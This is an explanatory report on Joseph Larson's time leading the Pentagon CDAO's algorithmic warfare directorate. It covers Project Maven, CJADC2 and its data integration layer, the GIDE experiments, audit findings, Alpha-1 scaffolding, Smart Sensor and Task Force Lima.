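# Joseph Larson and the Pentagon's Algorithmic Warfare Directorate

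## What the algorithmic warfare directorate was and how Larson came to lead it

Joseph P. Larson III was the first Deputy Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer for Algorithmic Warfare at the US Department of Defense. He took the post in June 2022, and his resignation took effect on 1 February 2024. He now leads OpenAI's work with governments. At the department, he ran the algorithmic warfare directorate, part of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which the department set up in 2022 to speed its adoption of data, analytics and AI. "CDAO" also refers to the officer who heads the office. The directorate dealt with warfighting, while other staff in the office dealt with the department's business side.

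Much of its work was for the combatant commands. The Army, Navy, Air Force and other services recruit, train and equip forces, but eleven combatant commands direct those forces in operations. Some, like Central Command in the Middle East, cover a region, and others, like Special Operations Command, cover a type of mission. Their commanders depend on sensors and databases that belong to several services, which is one reason to tackle the problem centrally.

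### Four offices merged into one

Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, ordered the creation of the CDAO in a memo dated 8 December 2021. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025), she made it the successor to the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and had it report directly to her. The center, established in 2018, had reported to the department's chief information officer. It coordinated AI projects worth more than $15 million a year and ran its own initiatives in fields such as predictive maintenance and disaster relief.

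The merger included three other parts of the Defense Department. The Defense Digital Service, which Defense Secretary Ash Carter founded in 2015, brought technologists from industry into government. The Chief Data Officer's office was responsible for making common, usable data sets available across the department. Advana was a data and analytics platform that developed within the comptroller's office, which manages the department's money. Craig Martell, a former machine learning executive at the ride-hailing company Lyft, became the merged office's first permanent chief.

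In a further memo, dated 1 February 2022, Hicks said the CDAO was to write policy, remove barriers to adoption, build shared digital infrastructure, send technical help in a crisis, and "selectively scale" proven tools. According to *Welcome*, a CDAO procurement briefing by Pikar and Kehner from around the end of 2023, the office then had five directorates, covering acquisition, algorithmic warfare, business analytics, digital services and policy. CJADC2, the effort to let US and allied forces share data and make decisions across every domain, had a separate office, so Larson's directorate did not handle all of the CDAO's work for warfighters.

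### What the Pentagon meant by algorithmic warfare

Robert Work, deputy secretary of defense until 2017, brought the phrase "algorithmic warfare" into official use. In *Algorithmic Warfare And Human-Machine Collaborative Battle Networks*, he called algorithmic warfare "the next logical evolutionary step in battle network development". A battle network is the chain of sensors, command posts and weapons through which a force finds something, decides what to do about it and acts. Work expected software to take over much of the sorting and interpreting along that chain, making it faster than an opponent's. Axios' *An insider's view of "algorithmic warfare"* (2021), which drew on an interview with Work, likened the AI in such a network to an aide-de-camp that interprets the sensor data and recommends actions, while a commander gives the orders.

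Algorithmic warfare here means applying AI and machine learning to wartime data so that people can understand a situation and decide sooner. It extends well beyond weapons. When the Pentagon set up its first algorithmic warfare team in 2017, Lawfare noted that the team's remit could include logistics, communications and managing intelligence collection.

Algorithmic warfare is easy to confuse with autonomous weapons. In algorithmic warfare, software detects objects and people judge what the detections mean. An autonomous weapon would be, for example, a munition that circles over an area, selects a radar by itself and dives on it with no further human order. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Katrina Manson, a reporter who has written a history of the 2017 team, described a case of algorithmic warfare in Somalia. The team had sent object-detection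 algorithms to a US base there to help analysts watching drone video. The software examined the video one frame at a time and often caught an object in one frame but missed it in the next, so its markers flickered, and the analysts soon stopped using it. The team then sent someone to work alongside them and tune the display, and eventually an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom no analyst had noticed.

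The line is less clear in practice than in the two examples. A Pentagon directive sorts weapons by their level of autonomy, but Just Security has noted that different groups use competing definitions of "autonomous weapons." Manson also told Hendrix that the 2017 team was trying from the start to put AI on drones, and perhaps missiles. One of Larson's own biographies lists "autonomy" among the things he oversaw at the CDAO.

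### The directorate and Project Maven

That 2017 team was Project Maven, which is often confused with Larson's later directorate because its formal name was the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team. Work created it on 26 April 2017 with a memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), in which he wrote that the department needed to "do much more, and move much faster" with AI. The under secretary of defense for intelligence oversaw the team. Its first assignment was the narrow one of building software to sort through surveillance drone video, because drones were collecting more than analysts could watch. Breaking Defense (2017) assured its readers that this was not an AI "with its finger on the launch button". According to an early Department of Defense account, the immediate goal was for the algorithms to recognise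 38 classes of objects, chosen for the fight against the Islamic State.

Maven was a single programme that began with one kind of data and made tools such as an algorithm that marks vehicles in drone footage. The directorate was a standing part of a larger office, with a remit across warfighting. Its work included Alpha-1, a portfolio of shared tools that teams across the department could use to build and test their own algorithms.

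The two organisations have since become more closely linked. The Maven Smart System, a command-and-control platform built by the software company Palantir, grew out of the project and now belongs to the office that was the CDAO. But they were separate when Larson moved from one to the other in 2022, and their similar names make the move easy to miss.

### Larson's route to the post

Larson is an intelligence officer in the Marine Corps Reserve who took part in the initial invasion of Iraq and later served with a counterterrorism task force. In 2016 the Marine Corps mobilised him to the office of the under secretary of defense for intelligence. There, according to Stanford Law School's *Lieutenant Colonel Joseph P. Larson III, United States Marine Corps Reserve*, he led a working group on artificial intelligence that took its recommendations to the deputy secretary, who turned the group into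 Project Maven.

The department's announcement of Larson's appointment dates Maven's founding to 2016, and later press reports repeat that year, while most other accounts give 2017. The dates differ because the working group began in 2016, but Maven became a formal body when Work signed the memo in April 2017. Larson was its deputy chief until 2019. The chief was Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel who, in Manson's account, drove the day-to-day work and supplied much of the vision.

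He also worked for two companies that sell to the Pentagon. At Anduril, which makes autonomous systems, he was senior director for joint command and control, surveillance and battle management, work close to what he later handled in government. Biographies differ on his title at Palantir. CSIS, a Washington think tank, lists him as head of AI policy and strategy, as did the Potomac Officers Club, a networking body for government contractors, in a biography it carried while he was in office. The club's more recent biography, *Joseph Larson*, describes him as a deployment strategist working with defence and intelligence customers. He may well have held both positions at different times.

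The sources are harder to reconcile on who ran Maven just before the directorate existed. Larson's biographies say he led the team in 2021 and 2022, on loan from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite and aerial imagery. The CDAO's *Leadership* page lists Cameron Stanley, who later became head of the whole office, as chief of the same team in the same two years. The accounts could both be accurate if one man followed the other. Larson may have come second, since his biographies say he held the job until June 2022, but the public record does not settle the question.

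The chief's job is better documented than the person who held it. The Defense Department inspector general's *Evaluation of Contract Monitoring and Management for Project Maven* (2022) found that the chief was also the technical monitor for all four of Maven's contracts and its one cooperative agreement, overseeing their execution day by day. The inspectors judged that the team had managed the work well but had not documented its methods, which was a risk because the department was preparing to hand Maven to a permanent owner. The team supplied the missing documents before the report was published in January 2022. Whoever was chief in those months was dealing with Maven's change from a small, fast project into one the wider department could run, which was close to what the CDAO would later ask of Larson.

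The department announced his appointment in June 2022. His task was to identify, deliver and scale technology for warfighting. He also took charge of the data and AI teams that the department had begun placing at the combatant commands under the ADA initiative, which predated the CDAO. He held the post as a member of the Senior Executive Service, the top tier of the career civil service.

Others in the directorate came from the merged offices. Its principal director, Army Colonel Thomas Kilbride, had overseen seven mission initiatives at the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. Its first chief strategy officer, Jinyoung Englund, arrived in August 2023 from the Defense Digital Service. In *DDS x AI Village for DEF CON 31*, Englund described her new job as aligning a strategy for the CDAO's data, analytics and AI platforms so that they would deliver "quality data" and secure AI to warfighters.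 That job is broader and more focused on infrastructure than the word "warfare" in the title suggests.

### The resignation and what became of the directorate

Larson's departure became public on 17 October 2023, more than three months before it took effect. Vincent's *Joe Larson, Pentagon's algorithmic warfare chief, resigning from CDAO* quoted a draft press release in which the office called him "an invaluable asset" and credited him with Alpha-1, Task Force Lima on generative AI, and Project Harbinger, which used machine learning to detect sounds. The office gave no reason for his departure and had no replacement ready. A spokesperson told MeriTalk, a government technology news site, that the office was announcing the departure as it began its search for a successor.

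The CDAO's undated *Col. Thomas Kilbride* page gives his title as acting deputy for algorithmic warfare. Larson was the first person in the post, so Kilbride most likely filled in during the months after Larson left. The directorate was still at work that spring. In DefenseScoop's *Chief strategy officer spotlights CDAO's near-term aims during period of transition* (2024), Englund said that Congress had passed the year's defence budget so late that her teams had less than two quarters to spend it, after months of preparing for government shutdowns. She also conceded that some of the CDAO's users were telling it "We're confused" about what the office did. Martell was leaving as well, and his successor, Radha Plumb, had begun reviewing the office's commitments.

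The directorate lost its name in that review. In DefenseScoop's *CDAO, the Pentagon's AI-accelerating office, undergoing restructuring before presidential transition*, Plumb described in December 2024 a new structure due to take full effect by 6 January 2025. Algorithmic warfare became "enterprise platform services", a division responsible for the infrastructure and software tools behind department-wide platforms such as Advana. The ADA initiative went to a sister division, mission analytics. Both divisions sat in a new Scaled Capabilities directorate, while command-and-control work stayed in a separate accelerator cell. The official organisation chart from the CDAO (2025), dated 13 February, shows no algorithmic warfare directorate.

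The directorate had been gone for months when Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg moved the whole CDAO under the under secretary for research and engineering on 14 August 2025. The CDAO (2025) said the move would accelerate the department's AI transformation. The Congressional Research Service called it "an effective demotion", because the office no longer reported to the deputy secretary. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who had directed both Maven and the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, thought the message to the force was "This isn't a priority." The critics had a precedent in the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings in commercial technology. Defence officials had reportedly complained that the unit lost influence when it reported through research and engineering, and Congress later required its director to report directly to the secretary.

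Andrew Mapes, then the CDAO's acting principal deputy, argued the reverse in May 2026, saying in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the office moved faster now that it did not have to maintain its own business office. He was defending the arrangement he worked under and offered no figures, but his claim is plausible.

By 2026 the office had reorganised again around mission areas for warfighters, intelligence and the wider enterprise, each with its own deputy. Davey Gibian, the warfighter deputy, was responsible for getting AI-enabled capabilities to commanders. His role was the closest to Larson's old one, though the office has not presented it as a continuation.

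On 13 November 2026, the department renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office, after an executive order directed federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". According to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026), existing programmes were to continue uninterrupted. The office's redesigned website names only two leaders, Stanley and Mapes. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Pentagon spokespersons, when asked, would not describe the other senior posts or confirm who was running the Maven Smart System.

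## How the directorate worked with combatant commands and the data integration layer

The clearest link between Larson's directorate and the combatant commands was the AI and Data Accelerator (ADA) initiative, which was a year old when he took charge of it. Hicks launched it in June 2021 with a memo, the Department of Defense's *Accelerating Data and Artificial Intelligence for the Warfighter* (2021). She wanted to speed up work on joint all-domain command and control by helping the commands integrate tools that had proved useful and use them more widely.

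Federal News Network reported at the launch that the Department of Defense planned to start sending data specialists to all eleven combatant commands within 30 days. The specialists would catalogue the data feeds that commanders were using to make decisions and, according to the department, stay on to keep the data complete. "Flyaway teams" would follow within about 90 days and apply algorithms to the cleaned-up data.

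Lieutenant General Michael Groen, then director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, gave two reasons for working inside the commands. Their staffs train to fight and need technical help organising data. Teams in a real headquarters also run into problems that don't show up in a laboratory, such as slow connections and unreliable servers. Groen expected the teams to find rules that needed changing too, including those behind the slow approvals for putting software on a military network.

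Three years later Radha Plumb, by then head of the CDAO, told C4ISRNET, a defence technology news site, that the teams had been "wildly successful", but she gave no figures. The team at Central Command had finished assessing the command's digital readiness and was building AI and data tools with its operators. The department wanted to extend the initiative's funding to 2029 and had requested $14 million for 2025, or about $1.3 million per command.

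The teams had also told Plumb that data access was a significant roadblock, partly because the department was struggling to automate and centralise its data. Plumb said her office learned from the teams' complaints where to spend money. This was useful, but after three years the teams still could not remove the problem they had identified. The data integration layer was the CDAO's attempt to deal with it centrally.

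### CJADC2 and the people who ran it

The data integration layer was part of CJADC2, or Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control. In Breaking Defense's *How GIDE grows* (2024), Martell explained that "combined" means with allies, "joint" means across the US services, and "all-domain" covers land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. Command and control is the long-standing practice of watching a battle and sending orders.

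CJADC2 is a concept, not a single system or programme. *Defense Command and Control* (2025), a report by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes the "swivel chair" method that CJADC2 is meant to replace. An analyst in an operations centre turns from one screen to another, reads data from systems that cannot exchange it, and types the results into another system. Officials at first promised to connect "every sensor-to-every shooter", but a senior Air Force official told GAO that people now largely regard that idea as unrealistic and unhelpful.

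In *Combined Joint All-Domain Command & Control (CJADC2)*, a slide deck for companies, the CDAO divided its share of the work into three lines: experimentation, the data integration layer, and mission command applications. In the experiments, military staffs tried out software on real operational problems. The data integration layer would connect the department's data to the software that needed it, and commanders and their staffs would use the mission command applications. The office appears to have paid for the layer's core software, while customers funded the applications and bought them through the office's contracts.

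Larson's role in the experiments and the data integration layer is hard to establish because the CJADC2 office was separate from his directorate. Martell told Congress in his *Statement for the Record* (2024) that the CDAO had created its CJADC2 team within the past year and that this team was leading development of the layer. Larson's directorate may have started some of the work before then, since it already had people in the commands. But the accounts of the experiments and the layer feature Martell, his deputy Margaret Palmieri, and Matthew Strohmeyer, an Air Force colonel who oversaw the experiments and, according to Breaking Defense, reported to Martell.

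It is less clear who managed the CJADC2 office as a whole day to day in Larson's time. By February 2025, the CDAO chart placed the office's three lines of work under an Advanced C2 Accelerator. MeriTalk reported that year that Lindsey Sheppard directed the accelerator.

### How the layer was meant to work

The CDAO's slides use long-range precision fires, meaning strikes on distant targets, to illustrate work without a shared layer. A developer writing software for such a strike first has to find the necessary data, then request access, bring in several feeds, convert them into a usable form and send the results to other applications. Someone working on a different application, or on the same application for a different mission, has to repeat these steps.

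The office described the result as one pipeline "per data source, per application, per mission thread". A mission thread is the full sequence of steps in one kind of operation. For a strike, it runs from data about a target, through the order to engage it, to a damage assessment.

An invented example gives a sense of the numbers. Suppose a command has 10 data sources, 6 applications and 4 mission threads. If every application needs every source in every mission, developers have to build:

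10 × 6 × 4 = 240 pipelines

With a shared layer, each source connects once to publish its data and each application connects once to find and read it:

10 + 6 = 16 connections

The second sum doesn't include the missions because all four use the same connections. Adding an eleventh source would require up to 24 more pipelines under the old method and one more connection under the new one.

The count multiplies sources by applications, so each new source adds the same 24 pipelines. The office called this an "exponential explosion of work", but exponential growth would mean that each new source multiplied the total by a fixed factor. The 240 is an upper limit, since few applications need every source.

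The comparison also overstates the shared layer's advantage because it counts only connections. Before 16 connections can replace 240 pipelines, the owners of the data have to agree on formats and decide who may see which data. Some of the data will also be on networks at different classification levels, and a connection to the layer does not by itself give anyone permission to move data between those networks.

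The CDAO chose a design called a data mesh, in which data stay with the organisations that produce them and common software makes the data available to others. In its reference architecture for such a mesh, the CDAO cited the department's 2023 strategy, which called for a "decentralized network among data providers and users". The slides for industry list four principles:

| Principle | What it means | Examples from the slides |
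|---|---|---|
| Domain-oriented ownership | The people closest to a kind of data are responsible for it | Service platforms, shared operational pictures, logistics |
| Data as a product | Owners publish data in a form that others can use | Target tracks, positions of friendly forces, available munitions |
| Self-serve platform | Developers can find and use data without a custom pipeline | Interface registry, search, subscriptions |
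| Federated computational governance | Software applies common rules automatically | Standards and policies written as code |

Most of the software is in the self-serve platform. Suppose a Navy office keeps the count of missiles aboard each ship. It lists an interface, through which other programs can request the count, in a shared registry. A developer building a planning tool at Indo-Pacific Command finds the interface in the registry and subscribes to it. The tool then receives an update whenever the Navy office publishes a new count, which programmers call publish and subscribe. A transform service converts the Navy's format into the tool's, and a provenance record shows where each number came from, which helps when two sources conflict.

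Much of the remaining work was organisational. The office planned to map the most important mission threads to the data they needed, identify an owner for each kind of data, and give those owners money or engineers to open up their systems. It also wanted the layer to keep working when units lost their connections. Edwards (2024) reported in *CDAO Gathering Info on Commercial Capabilities for CJADC2 Data Integration Layer* that the office had asked companies how they would synchronise data between different clouds and local computers when links were poor or cut.

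### The 2023 experiments and the "minimum viable capability"

The office developed the layer through the Global Information Dominance Experiments, or GIDE. Northern Command ran the early experiments, starting in 2020, and in 2022 Hicks told the CDAO to relaunch the series. Staff took part from working headquarters, using live data on operational networks.

The fifth GIDE, the CDAO's first, ran from 30 January to 2 February 2023. According to GovCIO Media's *Pentagon Developing Data Integration Layer to Enable JADC2*, the office planned four more that year. It held three. Martell wanted to judge them by "time to usability", the time until somebody could use a new tool, because a tool can arrive on schedule and then go unused. He told Congress he was still unclear how the office would measure this at every level.

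GIDE 6 ran from 5 June to 26 July, according to CDAO's *DoD Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office Hosts Sixth Global Information Dominance* (2023). Strohmeyer told Breaking Defense that during GIDE 6 the team looked at the British participants' screens and realised that the British could not see the data. By GIDE 8, he said, the team was sharing data with them.

The experiments also showed that building a global plan was laborious, mainly because of the procedure rather than the software. Each command sent its options to the Joint Staff in slides, emails and video calls, and the Joint Staff spent hundreds of hours combining them. Strohmeyer's team used much of the time between GIDE 6 and GIDE 7 to design a simpler procedure.

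ExecutiveGov's *DOD CDAO Wraps Up 8th Global Information Dominance Experiment for CJADC2* reported that GIDE 8 took two weeks in December and concentrated on global integration and joint fires. At the experiment, the department declared that it had achieved a "minimum viable capability" for CJADC2. The phrase adapts "minimum viable product", a software term for a bare working version that a team gives users early and improves with their feedback. Martell explained that "capability" had replaced "product" because the result combined software with staff procedures. He told Congress that it let the Joint Staff and the combatant commands "perform global integration", a much narrower scope than connecting the whole force.

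In DefenseScoop's *Experiments enabled a CJADC2 minimum viable capability*, Palmieri described the capability even more modestly, as "largely a connection of existing capabilities" that shared data in new ways, with some new applications and data services. It was not yet fully accessible, and Palmieri said the CDAO needed its 2024 budget to make it robust across the department. That budget was due to at least double, but Congress had not passed it.

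Hicks nevertheless announced in February 2024 that the capability was "real and ready now". Clark's *Hicks Announces Delivery of Initial CJADC2 Capability* reports that she called it reliable and said it worked with little delay, but would not reveal where it was or what it was for, citing security. In the same speech she said a combatant commander had told her that advances the command was counting on from the CDAO were "dead in the water" without the 2024 budget. Both statements could be true if a working version existed in a few places but the office could not afford to deploy it more widely, which fits Palmieri's account.

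The declaration established that staffs had used a set of connected tools on live networks to do a particular job. Nobody published test results showing how much faster or better their decisions became, or how the tools would perform if an enemy attacked the networks. The data integration layer was also unfinished. Federal News Network reported that the office first demonstrated a "completely vendor-agnostic" version, one that does not depend on any particular company's products, at GIDE 9, after the declaration.

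### What the auditors found

For its April 2025 report, the fullest outside account of CJADC2, GAO interviewed officials from all eleven combatant commands and found that the experiments had produced gains. Central Command said that data-sharing and processing tools demonstrated at a GIDE event let it identify and act on ten times as many targets in 24 hours as before. This figure is the command's own, and it measures the number of targets, not whether they were well chosen. The CDAO also joined two large systems so that planners could see at once whether supplies would support a proposed operation. Previously, planners had collected the logistics information separately and combined it in documents and slides.

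The auditors mainly criticized the department as a whole for having no framework for deciding which investments served CJADC2 or for tracking progress. Officials at several commands could not explain how their projects contributed. Central Command and European Command each had a separate environment for sharing data with allies. In January 2023 GAO had reported that the department had not yet defined which existing systems would contribute to the effort. A document from October 2024 finally listed 12 functions that CJADC2 systems should perform. The auditors welcomed this as a clearer target, but the document did not set funding priorities.

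Lessons also did not spread well between organisations. The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps ran its own successful series of experiments, but its officials said a lack of formal written guidelines made them hard for other units to copy. GAO warned that organisations could spend time on problems that others had already solved.

A data layer cannot remove several of the obstacles. Once somebody has marked information as not releasable to foreigners, changing the label is difficult, even when sharing would serve US interests. The auditors heard of one database with this label that was critical to cooperation with Australia and Britain. Also, if Australia and Japan have not agreed to share data with each other, the United States cannot put both in the same data-sharing environment, even if it has sharing agreements with each of them. The officials GAO interviewed knew of nobody working on the classification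 problem, and the leaders of CJADC2 said it was beyond their purview.

The department agreed with GAO that it should share lessons more widely and address the main obstacles. It only partly agreed that it needed a new framework, arguing that its existing process for managing groups of related programmes would, once mature, give the secretary the necessary information. GAO accepted that this could largely work if the process included clear guidance on investments and a way to measure progress. GAO lists all three recommendations as open on its website.

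The department's inspector general looked more closely at sharing with allies in *Evaluation of a Line of Effort in the DoD's Implementation* (2025). The department was making progress but still exchanged classified information with partners over separate networks instead of one integrated network. The Air Force was building the architecture to connect them without clearly defined standards for when a minimum viable version would be ready for release. This project is different from the capability Hicks announced, but it covers much of what "combined" refers to in CJADC2.

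### The layer in 2026

By the time of GAO's report, the CDAO had changed its plans under new leadership. Officials told the auditors that the department would have no single data repository or integration layer. They now described the layer as a computing environment that connects data held in many existing systems. Dropping the single layer was probably a smaller change than it sounds, because the data mesh design had always left data with their owners.

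Parts of the original plan continue under other names. CDAO's *DoD Chief Digital and AI Office Announces Award of Edge Data Integration* (2024) reports that in December 2024 the office moved a data mesh for front-line units from prototype to production, after testing it in the GIDE series. The following spring, the office used the technology in a large Army exercise in the Pacific and left some of the nodes, which store and pass on data, with Indo-Pacific Command. An internal document described in DefenseScoop's *CDAO leaves edge data mesh nodes behind with Indo-Pacom* (2025) called the exercise use the first successful demonstration of the system. The government owns the software, which can exchange data across several networks and formats when communications are poor.

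Two larger platforms have taken over much of the rest. The first is the War Data Platform, which was developed from Advana, the department's analytics platform, and supplies data for warfighting and intelligence. The older Advana environment still supports finance and audits. Mapes told Federal News Network that the CDAO's priority was "modernizing the data layer". In March 2026, Feinberg made the second platform, the Maven Smart System, a programme of record, which gives it an established place in the department's budget.

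Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, told Congress that the two platforms had helped US forces strike more than 13,000 targets in Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran. He wrote in one place that they had cut targeting timelines from days to seconds, and in another that they had cut the time needed to synchronise targeting from weeks to hours. He may have meant different steps, but he did not explain how either reduction was measured. The statement does not mention the data integration layer by name, but it commits the department to considering whether to centralise its CJADC2 work as part of Maven's transition.

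According to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027* (2026), the Defense Department planned to spend just over $240 million on mission command applications in fiscal 2026 and requested more than $2 billion for 2027, to move beyond "fragmented deployments". More than $1.5 billion of the 2027 request would expand access to the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds.

Officials had already told GAO that they feared becoming locked into one company because the CDAO's experiments relied on a particular contractor's AI software. The Department of Defense describes Maven's data environment as government-owned and has opened it to other companies' applications. The 2027 request includes money for those companies to develop more. That should give commands more applications to choose from, but replacing the underlying platform could still be expensive.

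## AI scaffolding and the projects credited to Larson

In its farewell statement, the CDAO described Alpha-1, the establishment of Task Force Lima and Project Harbinger as "the completion of major accomplishments" under Larson within the office's first year. In the official version, which MeriTalk published, the CDAO also said the department was making progress on AI adoption "as a result of Larson's efforts".

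Employers write such statements to thank people, and this one is imprecise about dates. Hicks established the CDAO in February 2022 but did not set up Task Force Lima until August 2023. Alpha-1 received its first dedicated funding in March 2024, after Larson had left. The Navy was already working on Harbinger in 2018.

### What scaffolding is

AI scaffolding is the CDAO's term for the shared tools and services people need to build, test and maintain AI systems. In CSIS's *AI Transformation at the DOD* (2024), Plumb listed a development environment with enough computing power, labelled data, and the means to test a system and manage its risks. Labelled data could be video frames with every truck marked.

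Developers use those tools to make finished AI applications, such as a program that points out trucks to a drone crew. Captain Xavier Lugo, a Navy logistics officer who headed the directorate's scaffolding division, distinguished these applications from the tools in CSIS's *Scaling AI-enabled Capabilities at the DOD* (2024). "We are not building models," he said. He wanted whoever had the problem to build the model. That would usually be a programme office, which buys and looks after a particular military system, and its contractors.

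Commanders use the data integration layer during operations, while developers use scaffolding mostly before a model reaches a command. The two can still complement each other, because operational data make good training material. Strohmeyer, who ran the GIDE experiments, said at the same event that data from the layer were ready to start flowing to Alpha-1's developers, though the office had "a long ways to go".

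Alpha-1 was the part of the scaffolding that the CDAO was buying for the whole department. Lugo insisted that it was a portfolio, not a platform, although Martell used both words in his testimony to Congress. *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO)*, a summary of the fiscal 2025 budget by the contract-data company HigherGov, lists Alpha-1 as one piece of a larger "AI/ML Scaffolding" project. The rest of the scaffolding included older development platforms and separate work on testing.

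### What Alpha-1 offered

Lugo's team began with data labelling, where it had found the biggest gap. The more advanced programmes already had labelling services, but the department did not necessarily own the data or have the right to share that data, and the tools did not work together. Alpha-1 offered everyone a common labelling service. If one programme needed less labelling than it had planned, Lugo could give the spare capacity to another.

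The service was optional, but programmes that used it had to share their data with others and keep their systems compatible. By March 2024 its users included Smart Sensor, Harbinger, a Coast Guard project that detects objects at sea, and the Army's Project Linchpin, which supplies AI services to other Army programmes. Lugo said using the service let Linchpin start labelling 18 months to two years ahead of its own schedule.

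Much of the rest was at an earlier stage. Martell told Congress that the office was demonstrating five commercial development platforms and investing in simulators, some for a single autonomous vehicle and others for a fleet. It was also assembling test tools. According to Federal News Network, the scaffolding would include federated model catalogues. For autonomous vehicles, Alpha-1 covered only perception, the software that interprets sensor data. Programme offices still had to develop the software that controls the vehicle.

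The word "completion" in the statement therefore doesn't fit Alpha-1. When Larson left, his directorate had planned the portfolio and probably had the labelling service running, but Congress had not yet passed the budget that would pay for the rest. That July, Plumb still called the next year's $150 million request for scaffolding "seed money". She hoped the services and commands would share the cost once they saw that the scaffolding worked.

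### One model's path from video to drone

Take a model that finds boats in drone video. The example is invented, but it uses the parts that the CDAO described.

The drone records hours of video, much of it showing empty water. Engineers pick out the useful stretches and split them into frames, and labellers draw a box around each boat and note its type. The engineers then set some of the labelled frames aside for testing, because a model's score on frames it has learned from is a poor guide to how it will do on new ones.

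Next, a contractor trains the model in a development environment. For unclassified data, this could be SUNet, where companies can test their software on the department's data before it goes onto a military network. For secret data, the CDAO was testing commercial platforms on the department's secret network. A simulator can supply scenes the drone has rarely filmed, such as small boats in heavy seas.

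Suppose the test frames contain 1,000 boats, and the model marks 900 objects, of which 810 really are boats.

Recall, the share of boats it found: 810 ÷ 1,000 = 81%

Precision, the share of its detections that were right: 810 ÷ 900 = 90%

The model has missed 190 boats and raised 90 false alarms. A crew looking for a boat in distress would probably accept more false alarms to miss fewer boats, while an overworked analyst might prefer the opposite. Good scores also aren't enough to get a model into service. Plumb said the CDAO and the Pentagon's independent office for operational testing still had to work out which records a development environment should produce.

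If the model passes, its owner lists it in a federated catalogue, where each organisation keeps its own models but others can find them. The entry could include a model card, a short description of the training data, test results and known limits. *Breaking Down the DOD's Chief Digital & AI Office Budget for FY25* (Martin, 2025) lists model cards among the test products in the CDAO's plans. With a good entry, a Coast Guard team could adapt a Marine Corps model instead of building one from scratch.

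Engineers then package the model with the software it depends on, so that it runs on the drone's computer as it did in testing. The model gets worse when conditions change, for example if the drone moves to a coast with different boats and light. Martin describes another CDAO tool that monitors models in use for this "data drift". The new video goes back to the labellers, and the engineers retrain and retest the model.

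### Smart Sensor

Smart Sensor, which predates Larson's directorate, is a real example of this cycle. The AI software runs aboard an MQ-9 Reaper, a large remotely piloted aircraft, and detects objects in its video. Munoz, in *JAIC Smart Sensor plays key role in USAF advanced ISR pod prototype*, reports that the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center worked on it with the Air Force's research laboratory and General Atomics, which makes the Reaper. They flew a prototype pod containing a powerful computer on an MQ-9 in North Dakota.

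The computer has to be on the aircraft because video takes up so much of the link to the ground. Assume that the video needs 5 megabits (5,000 kilobits) a second. If the aircraft sends only a short message about each object, giving its type, position and the time, a message might be 8 kilobits. Ten of them a second would come to 80 kilobits:

5,000 ÷ 80 = 62.5

The messages would need less than a sixtieth of the capacity. The real figures will differ, but the saving is large enough that a crew could keep track of targets over a badly jammed link. But people on the ground could no longer check the model's work fully. A small still image with each message would help them reject false alarms, but they could not notice a boat the model had missed.

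In fiscal 2023 the team took Smart Sensor on a deployment with Indo-Pacific Command. According to Martell, it wanted to run the software in an operational setting, collect sensor data and get information off the drone more effectively. It also had to retrain the software quickly for use at sea, because it had been prepared for missions over land. This retraining was the closest thing to a trial of the scaffolding idea, since fast retraining depends on fast labelling and testing. Martell called the deployment "extremely useful" but conceded that some objectives "need to be further addressed". He did not name those objectives or give figures for accuracy, retraining time or bandwidth.

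He also told Congress that Smart Sensor was on track to reach initial operating capability, when a first unit can use a system in operations, on the Marine Corps' planned schedule of the first quarter of fiscal 2026 (October to December 2025). But Lieutenant Colonel Leigh Irwin, who directed the Marines' Reaper programme, said in DefenseScoop's *Marines pursuing AI for sensor autonomy on multi-mission tactical drones* that the sensor work with the CDAO would take longer than expected "because AI is hard". She did not expect the tools to be ready in 2026 and hoped for them before the end of the decade.

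By spring 2025 the Marines were again giving the earlier date. DefenseScoop's *Marine Corps to receive new smart sensor system for MQ-9 Reaper drones* (2025) reports that Lieutenant Colonel Eric Duchene expected Smart Sensor to be released in the last quarter of that year, bundled with a pod called Sky Tower II. But Janes, reporting on the same conference, said the pod was heading for initial operating capability in 2026. The Marines have since reached that milestone on "a slew of capabilities" for their Reapers, according to Everstine's *Marine Corps MQ-9 Upgrade Reaches IOC*. Smart Sensor may well be one of them, but that report doesn't establish that it arrived in the planned quarter.

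It is also uncertain whether Smart Sensor belonged to Larson's directorate. Martell credited it to the CDAO without naming a directorate, and the farewell statement did not mention it. Lugo described it as a former Joint Artificial Intelligence Center programme that was moving to the Marine Corps and using his division's labelling service. The directorate would have been the obvious place for it until the move, particularly since Kilbride had overseen the center's mission initiatives. But the only firm evidence is that the directorate supplied it with labelled data.

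### Task Force Lima

The credit for Task Force Lima is easier to support. Hicks announced it in a memo dated 10 August 2023, *Establishment of Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Department of Defense, 2023). The task force was to study how the department could use generative AI, including large language models, and how to limit the risks. Under the memo, the CDAO would chair it "through its Algorithmic Warfare Directorate". Lugo led the task force itself and had spent two months preparing it.

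Hicks gave the group 18 months. Within 30 days it issued interim guidance that let people experiment under existing rules on sensitive data and made them accountable for anything they produced with AI's help. Lugo's team then asked the whole department for ideas. By March 2024 it had collected close to 230 use cases, including one to help chaplains write sermons. The ideas came from junior enlisted personnel as well as Strategic Command.

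The task force also worked with the GIDE experiments. At GIDE 9, logistics staff had to recommend a way to move supplies, some with a generative AI tool and some without. Strohmeyer told CSIS that such tools had shown promise in the experiments for searching open-source information and writing first drafts, but he gave no scores. Lugo had concluded that the department had no reason to build its own foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. He estimated that each would cost around half a billion dollars, not counting updates.

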